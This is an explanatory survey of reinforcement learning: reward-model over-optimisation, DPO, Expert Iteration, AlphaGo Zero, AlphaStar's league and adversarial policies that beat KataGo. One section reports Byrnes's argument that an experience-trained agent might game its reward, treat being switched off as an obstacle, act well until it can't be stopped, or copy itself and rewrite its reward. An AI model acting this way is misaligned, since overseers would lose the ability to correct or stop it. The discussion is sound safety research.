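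Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at about the same divergence. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

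If developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons k times, at equal distances during training, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

The experiment measures only the gap between the small model and the gold one. Human evaluators can also be wrong about what they want, as with the gripper, and a gold model can't reproduce that error. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

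### Newer reward models

In 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

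That peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only 40 per cent. For the smallest model, log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held for all three model sizes, and with random errors in a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified case. With a permitted divergence of K, the gain is at most

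σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true scores and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit, and the policy risks over-optimisation. The divergence that a set of comparisons can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size.

The proof that no reward model can beat this limit assumes that the scores of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models might do better because they generalise, for instance by learning that a factual error is bad in any answer. But the measured peaks grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. Newer models therefore still seem to be limited by the comparisons they learn from, though the experiment used no human labels, trained no policies and did not compare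 old and new reward models directly.

### Dropping the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a known result about the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. That policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

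reward = β log(π_new / π_original) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels. The program can put the remaining terms into the formula for P(A preferred) and adjust the policy directly until it predicts people's choices. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. The ratio for A is then four times the ratio for B, so the policy implies that people prefer A with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward, much like the one Li and colleagues found after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

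This simplifies training but doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted this family of methods. They measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

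### Rewarding consequences

In all these methods, people judge behaviour by how it looks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this limits what an agent can learn, because it can't discover strategies that its evaluators fail to appreciate. They want rewards that measure what an action leads to. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would depend on how the cake tasted to someone who ate it, rather than on an expert's guess from the recipe.

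There are many such measurements, including exam results, energy use, profit and heart rate, and the problem is to choose among them. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and turns these measurements into a reward for the agent to train on. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, while for learning Spanish it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to adjust which measurements the network rewards.

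Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same two levels as Singh and colleagues' reward design problem, with satisfaction as the task metric. They hope that a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning. They offer the proposal as a sketch of one possible approach, without an algorithm or an experiment. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the idea.

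Another blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, criticizes the proposal for not explaining how the network would choose. For example, a user who gets up an hour early to run takes more steps but sleeps less, and the system needs some way to determine whether that counts as progress. Designers of driving rewards face the same difficulty when they weigh speed against comfort.

### Byrnes's objection

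Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control this type of agent, replied to the proposal in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, but does not think Silver and Sutton have a workable way to choose its reward. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for exercise could force the user to keep going.

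Byrnes acknowledges that these examples simplify the proposal, which also includes feedback. A user who found the tracker on a paint shaker would presumably complain, and the network would stop rewarding those steps, but this correction depends on the user finding it. The evaluators who watched the gripper also gave feedback, and they rewarded the robot for looking successful.

Byrnes expects the usual practice of adjusting rewards by trial and error to work for a while and then fail badly. An agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off as an obstacle, and might behave well until its designers could no longer stop it.

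A correct reward might not be enough either, because an agent usually chooses plans by its own learned estimate of their value, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the agent acts. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug they would enjoy. If the agent copies itself elsewhere or rewrites its reward, the correction comes too late.

Byrnes thinks today's chatbots are less worrying because they get most of their behaviour from human writing. Agents that learn almost everything from experience would lack that, and would need a reward function that makes them care about people, which nobody knows how to write. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton's network could interpret a request made in ordinary words, but somebody would still have to train it to do so correctly.

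Plenty of evidence supports the first part of the objection, including the boat in the lagoon and the thrown package. The prediction of a sudden failure depends on abilities that Byrnes expects future agents to have, so no experiment on present systems could settle it.

Silver and Sutton do not appear to have answered Byrnes's post, but readers did in the comments. One suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems, in which case they would have the tools to control those systems by the time they built them. The reader pointed to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two models from early 2025. Byrnes replied that companies could probably use existing methods to train flagrant lying and cheating out of such models, but that the argument was about later systems that rely almost entirely on reinforcement learning.

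Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning must produce an agent that schemes for reward, since it might instead produce habits and aversions, as it seems to in people. Byrnes answered that the danger doesn't depend on the agent thinking about reward. He added that continued learning would correct the agent's habits whenever they led to less reward, unless the agent had done something irreversible or had deliberately avoided the situations that would have corrected it.

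## Learning by imitating one's own search: Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

When a game has a clear winner, nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour, but the result is a single number for hundreds or thousands of moves. This is partly why the Dota 2 and Generals.io agents needed enormous numbers of games. A program that can look ahead can also get a training target for every move, without anyone writing a reward for good moves.

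The method works because a policy combined with search usually plays better than the policy alone. The policy picks a move immediately, while the search tries several moves and checks where they lead. Training the policy to copy the search's choices makes it stronger. The next search uses the improved policy, so it finds better moves for the policy to copy.

Suppose an untrained policy in the four-square corridor always steps left, and the search tries each possible first step once and then follows the policy. From C, only a step right reaches G and earns the reward. From A and B, neither step earns anything, because the policy then steps left. The first round therefore teaches the policy only to step right at C. In the second round, a step right from B leads to C, where the policy now continues to G, so the policy learns to step right at B too. In the third round, it learns the same at A.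 The policy now walks straight to the goal, although each search tried alternatives only for the first step.

### The Expert Iteration algorithm

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this method Expert Iteration. They compare the policy to human intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning. The policy is the apprentice, and the slower player that combines it with search is the expert. Their algorithm runs as follows:

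1. Start with an apprentice π₀, which may be completely untrained.
2. Build an expert π₀* by adding search to π₀.
3. Repeat the remaining lines for rounds i = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Let the previous apprentice πᵢ₋₁ play against itself, and collect a set of positions Sᵢ from its games.
5. Run the previous expert πᵢ₋₁* on each position in Sᵢ and store the position with the expert's recommendation. These pairs form the dataset Dᵢ.
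6. Train a new apprentice πᵢ to predict the recommendations in Dᵢ.
7. Build a new expert πᵢ* by adding search to πᵢ.

Ordinary imitation learning keeps the same expert throughout, so the apprentice has little to learn once it has caught up. Line 7 replaces the expert with a better one. Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. The reward enters only through the search, which counts wins in simulated games.

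### Tree search

Anthony and colleagues tested the algorithm on Hex, using a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the north and south edges with a chain of stones, and White by connecting the west and east edges.

Their expert used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many games. The tree starts with the current position. Each simulation follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position, adds that position to the tree, and plays random moves from there to the end of the game. The program then records the result for every move along the path. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

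Within the tree, each simulation chooses the move a with the highest score:

r(a)/n(a) + c√(log n / n(a)).

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, r(a) is how many of those simulations it won, and n is the number of visits to the position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose a position has two legal moves and 100 visits. Move A has won 48 of 80 simulations, and move B has won 11 of 20. With c at 0.25, the value used for the plain search, A scores 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66 and B scores 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67. The next simulation therefore tries B, since its lower win rate may be due to chance.

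A trained apprentice helps by adding a bonus to each move's score:

w × p(a) / (n(a) + 1),

where p(a) is the probability that the apprentice gives the move. Anthony and colleagues set w to 100. A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, far more than any win rate, so the search tries it early. After 99 visits the bonus is 0.3, and after 999 it is 0.03. The apprentice thus decides where the search looks first, but the simulated results count for more as the search goes on.

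### The Hex experiments

The first apprentice learned from a plain search with no network, run on 100,000 positions. Anthony and colleagues compared two training targets: the move the search chose, and the proportion of simulations it spent on each move. If the search tried one move 5,200 times and another 4,800 times, training on the chosen move counts the other move as wrong, while training on the proportions gives the two moves targets of 0.52 and 0.48.

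Both networks predicted the search's chosen move about 53 per cent of the time, but the one trained on proportions was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, enough to win about 57 per cent of games. Anthony and colleagues explain that this target penalises a wrong choice less when the two moves are almost equally good, so training focuses on the decisions that matter. After training on another 300,000 positions, that network played without looking ahead and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied.

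They then used this network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97 per cent of games against the plain version. The network made the search about twice as slow, but using the extra time to run twice as many plain simulations would have won only 56 per cent of games.

They also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, which trains the network directly on wins and losses, starting both methods from the same network. Expert Iteration learned faster and reached a higher level for the same number of network evaluations, with little variation between its five runs. Since both methods also used the same reward, this is good evidence that the search was responsible for the improvement.

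Once they had enough data, the researchers also trained the network to estimate who would win from each position, which made the expert even stronger. They tested the final agent against MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. MoHex includes a hand-written theorem prover that rules out bad moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the agent won 75.3 per cent of games when MoHex had the same number and 59.3 per cent when MoHex had 100,000. It won 55.6 per cent when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the agent took.

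The researchers could not get a newer version, MoHex 2.0, to run. It was about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11×11 board, so the result does not show that their agent was the best Hex program of its time.

### AlphaGo Zero

A team at DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go, using roughly 100,000 times as much computation by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the result, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The earlier AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games.

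Its network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each move. The other is v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. The search doesn't play random moves to the end of the game. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's v instead. Each simulation chooses the move with the highest value of

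Q(a) + k × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average v found after move a, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves and k is a constant. In the current position, the program also mixes random noise into p so that the search may try any move.

During training the program played both sides, with 1,600 simulations per move. For each position it stored π, the share of visits that went to each move, and z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. It then trained the network to reduce the loss

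(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's proportions π. The third penalizes large values of the network's parameters θ to reduce overfitting, and is weighted by a small constant c, set to 0.0001.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, v is 0.2 and k is 1. The table gives invented results for 1,600 simulations, leaving out the noise.

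| Move | Network's p | Visits | Average value Q | Search score | Target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.25 | 0.261 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.21 | 0.259 | 0.05 |

The scores are nearly equal because each simulation visits the move with the highest score, which lowers that score. The network gave A a higher probability than B, but B led to better positions, so it took many more visits to bring B's score down to the level of the others.

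The second term of the loss is

−(0.25 log 0.60 + 0.70 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.10) ≈ 1.09.

It would be 0.75 if p matched π exactly, so training shifts probability from A to B. If the player to move wins the game, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and training raises v. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and training lowers v.

The network learns to prefer B in either case, whereas an algorithm that trains the policy only on the result would make B less likely after a loss. In AlphaGo Zero, a game's result affects the choice of moves only indirectly, by improving the value estimates that later searches use.

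### Results in Go

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

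To compare self-play with human examples, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from an online Go server. This network was better than AlphaGo Zero's at predicting the winners of professional games. It was also better at predicting human moves, matching the move played 60.4 per cent of the time on games from that server. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Unlike the fixed set of human games, the games AlphaGo Zero learned from kept getting better.

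### What the designers still supplied

AlphaGo Zero's designers wrote no reward for capturing stones, surrounding territory or any other sign of good play. After three hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of influence and territory. Rewarding captures to speed up early learning might have made the program's initial focus on them harder to lose.

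The designers still had to supply the rule for deciding who won. Even in Go this required a decision, because the scoring systems people use don't give a clear result if the game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, under which a program can score any final position. They judged the test matches by Chinese rules, so the reward differed slightly from the task metric.

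The program also received the rules for legal moves, the layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. A new network took over producing the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best network.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the use of symmetry, the 55 per cent test and the tuning of search settings for each game. The resulting program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost identical settings, using a separate network for each. In 100-game matches, it beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo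 Zero trained for three days 60–40.

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the next position, the legal moves and whether the game was over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules in the search with a learned network. The network takes the current position and a sequence of possible moves, and predicts the rewards, value and policy that would follow, without having to reconstruct the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. The environment still supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the result or score. Learning the rules therefore doesn't correct a bad reward, and in CoastRunners a program like MuZero would still have trained on the points.

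### When the search is no better than the policy

The policy can learn from the search only while the search finds better moves than the policy does, and this advantage may shrink during training. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, measured it on 9×9 Hex with 800 simulations per move. Tree search raised the rating of a network from early in training by 481 Elo points, one from halfway through by 244, and the final one by 171. Some of this decline may come from the test, which used every legal opening move. Many openings give one player a large advantage, and strong players are more likely to exploit it. The gain from search was much larger in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network, after 40 days of training, had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

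Differences in strength between search methods can also grow during training. The 2019 study compared two methods that don't build a tree. One simulates games with a fixed policy, while the other, policy gradient search, adjusts the policy to the current game as it simulates. With the same networks, policy gradient search was about 65 Elo points stronger on average. Each method then served as the expert in a full training run. The agent trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with the fixed policy lost to it by 540 to 108, which implies a gap of about 335 Elo points between the two agents. A third agent, trained with tree search, was stronger than both.

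With too few simulations, a search can be worse than the policy. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Playing by the policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most probable moves misses the third and earns 0. Training the policy to copy this search would teach it to stop choosing the only good move.

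Gumbel MuZero first draws the moves to try at random, without repeats, according to the policy's probabilities. The first move drawn is worth as much on average as the policy's own choice, so picking the better of two drawn moves can't lower the average. In the example, the two moves drawn include the good one 49 per cent of the time, so a search that always picks the better one earns 0.49 on average. The full method also takes the policy's preferences into account when choosing among the moves it has tried. It did much better than MuZero with few simulations and about as well with many.

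Learning can still work with few simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised to find that MuZero learned an effective policy in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. It learned much better with more simulations.

### When the value estimates are wrong

Danihelka and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the search evaluates moves correctly. Suppose two moves are worth 0.5 and 0.4, but the search estimates them at 0.45 and 0.6. The search then selects the worse move, and the policy learns to play it. Extra simulations help only if they reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

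Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, propose changing the policy less when an estimate is uncertain. They take each move's estimated advantage, meaning how much better it appears than the policy's average, and multiply it by

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate, and τ² is the expected variance of the true advantages. If the two are equal, the method halves the estimated advantage, and if σ² is four times as large as τ², it keeps a fifth. Shrinking the estimates this way improved the combined results in tests that included Gumbel AlphaZero on chess and 9×9 Go.

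The formula assumes that the errors average out to zero, so it can't correct a network that consistently overrates one kind of position. Training on the results of real games can, but only if the games reach those positions and one side plays the moves that expose the error. In self-play both sides share the same misjudgement, so a champion program can keep a serious weakness.

### When there is no simulator

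A tree search has to try a move, see what follows, then go back and try another. A Go program can do this because it has the rules, but a robot can't undo a fall. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of a simulator, but it needs a great deal of experience to learn that model. The main version used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. Another version used only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, by searching its stored games again with the latest network.

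The learned model may also be less accurate than the real rules. In Go, MuZero's search kept improving when given up to 100 times as much time as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped less, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think may be due to errors in the model.

Chance makes tree search harder even with a perfect simulator. The tree is useful only if simulations return to the same positions often enough to compare moves, and random events spread them over too many positions. AlphaGo Zero and MuZero don't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker and Generals.io, because the program doesn't know which position to search from.

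Researchers have since adapted the method to some of these cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Stochastic MuZero for environments that involve chance, and Sampled MuZero for very large or continuous sets of actions, such as the forces a robot can apply. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) combines Sampled MuZero with the Gumbel method, but the combined method's guarantee of improvement still depends on reliable value estimates.

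Formal mathematics is an easier case, because a proof checker can take the place of the game's rules. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system inspired by AlphaZero that learned to find proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

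## Where self-play falls short: StarCraft II and Go

AlphaGo Zero and the Generals.io agent both reached the top of their games by playing against themselves for a win/loss reward. But an agent that trains only against versions of itself can still lose to a strategy that none of them uses.

### What self-play can guarantee

The best guarantee is for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measure a policy by its exploitability, which is the average score the best possible opponent gets against it when that opponent plays each side half the time. A policy with an exploitability of 0 at least breaks even on average against any opponent. Two such policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player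 can gain by changing only their own policy.

Simple self-play may never find a strategy that can't be exploited. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because paper beats it every time. If the learner always trains against its latest version until it has the best reply, it switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so the agent seems to be improving even though it is repeating the same three strategies.

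In fictitious play, a remedy from 1951, each new version is the best reply to an equal mix of all earlier versions. Suppose the agent starts with rock and switches moves whenever two replies are equally good. Its first nine versions play rock four times, paper twice and scissors three times. The best reply to this mix gains only 1/9 of a point per game, and the mix approaches one third of each move as training continues. Only the mix is guaranteed to converge this way, and the latest version still plays a single move.

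Finding a best reply in a large game means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem in every round. Most systems instead adjust a network's probabilities a little at a time. According to Rudolph and colleagues, plain self-play of this kind generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically when players have hidden information.

### AlphaStar's use of human games

StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, has many strategies that beat one another in cycles. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game. AlphaStar makes thousands of decisions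 in about ten minutes, choosing from roughly 10²⁶ options each time. Its main reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting.

An agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse results when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The researchers therefore used human games in three ways:

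- Before any reinforcement learning, each agent learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent.
- During reinforcement learning, the agent received a penalty for moving away from this imitation policy.
- The main agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy drawn at random from the human games.

The strategy consisted of a player's first 20 buildings and units, in order, and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared in the game. One extra reward depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and AlphaStar's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Each extra reward was active a quarter of the time.

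These rewards encourage a strategy whether or not it wins, so they lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. They were meant to keep the agent practising many kinds of play. In its public matches, AlphaStar could choose its own strategy.

### The league

To avoid cycles, the researchers trained twelve agents together in a league and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. By the end of the 44-day run, the league had almost 900 players. It had three kinds of agent:

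- Three main agents, one per race, had to beat everybody. They spent 35 per cent of their games on self-play and 50 per cent on past players of all kinds. The rest were against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents. Once they beat all three in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the program stored a copy and reset them to the imitation policy.
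- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

Against past players, fictitious play would waste many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar instead chose each opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Agents that were struggling used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. With p set to 2 for illustration, three past players would get these shares of the games:

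| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

A rare strategy that beats the agent hardly affects the agent's average win rate, so an agent that plays every opponent equally often could ignore it. Giving more games to opponents that beat the agent makes it keep facing that strategy until it learns to counter it.

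### What the human data and the league added

AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official server and reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The policy trained only by imitation was rated above 84 per cent of them.

The researchers tested the parts of the method in shorter runs, on one map and with only Protoss players. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" bot scores 418.

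| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| Plus the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Most of the gain after imitation came from keeping the agent close to human play during training, so starting from imitation was not enough. The short training runs may partly explain the result without human data. Agents rewarded only for winning learned Dota 2 and Generals.io without human games, though the Generals.io agent needed a curriculum.

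Plain self-play earned a surprisingly high rating of 1,519, compared with 1,540 for a mix of self-play and games against past players. But its win rate against whichever past version it did worst against averaged only 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mix. Plain self-play had forgotten how to beat some of its predecessors, but this barely affected its rating.

Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles in the full league, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents had therefore mostly stopped cycling, although many cycles were still possible in the game.

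### An attack on a superhuman Go program

Go seems safer for self-play because both players see the whole board, so a perfect player has no need to randomise. Some researchers had also argued that cycles become rarer in such games as players improve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses a version of AlphaGo Zero's training loop.

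The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary's tree search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to its parameters. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, training started against an early version, moved on to later ones, and then gradually increased KataGo's search.

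The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones, even doomed ones. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the corrected program. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

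The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on good home hardware. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary, so Go has a cycle even at superhuman level. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

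### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new version of KataGo using 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 simulations per move.

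Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions and two other defences. These are results for newly trained attackers when the defender used 65,536 simulations per move:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% |
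| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring. The nine-round defence resembles AlphaStar's use of main exploiters. After the ninth round, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, trained with 26 per cent as much computation, still won 42 per cent of games against it. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, so the defender seems to have learned particular shapes of the ring instead of the general idea.

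KataGo's developer had suspected that the weakness came from the network's design, because it evaluated groups of stones from local patterns. The transformer result makes that explanation less likely. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. But they didn't train a Go program without self-play, so the weakness could also come from neural networks more generally.

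### Top play without a league

Strong play in games with hidden information may not require training as elaborate as the league. Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods on five such games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Players can face millions of different situations in these games, but exploitability can still be computed exactly. Across 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play and other game theory did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to better results. The ordinary methods needed careful tuning and more regularisation than usual, which pushed them towards more varied play.

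One of these methods, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy π that maximises

E[q] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action. The second penalizes moving away from a fixed policy ρ, such as one that chooses all actions equally often, and the third limits the size of the update. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reward-model researchers use for the same purpose.

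Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second term helps. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best reply is always paper, which starts the cycle. With α = 1, ρ equal for all moves and the third term left out, the reply is 33 per cent rock, 42 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. The reply to that is 28, 36 and 36 per cent, so the swings shrink towards equal shares. With α = 0.3, the first reply has 62 per cent paper and the next has 63 per cent scissors, so the swings grow. A weaker pull towards ρ therefore needs smaller updates, which the third term provides.

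In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that, in two-player zero-sum games, a related method approaches an equilibrium of the regularised game. That equilibrium can differ from the original game's, so in practice researchers weaken the regularisation as training goes on.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash, another regularised self-play agent, had reached a top-three ranking on a large online platform (DeepMind, 2022). The 2025 paper's agent, Ataraxos, began with strong regularisation and large updates and reduced both during training. It used no human games and no league, and cost a few thousand dollars to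 train. It also searches during play, using a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Straka and colleagues likewise needed only self-play with a bonus for varied play in Generals.io. These results show that a league isn't always necessary for top play, but they don't settle whether AlphaStar needed one, because StarCraft II is a different game and nobody in these studies repeated AlphaStar's training with the newer methods.

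### Beating strong players and being hard to exploit

A ranking measures an agent's results against its current opponents. If everyone on a rock-paper-scissors ladder plays rock 60 per cent of the time and the other moves 20 per cent each, an agent that always plays paper gains 0.4 points per game and comes first. Its exploitability is still 1, because an opponent that always plays scissors would beat it every game. An agent that plays each move equally often only breaks even on this ladder, but no opponent can beat it on average.

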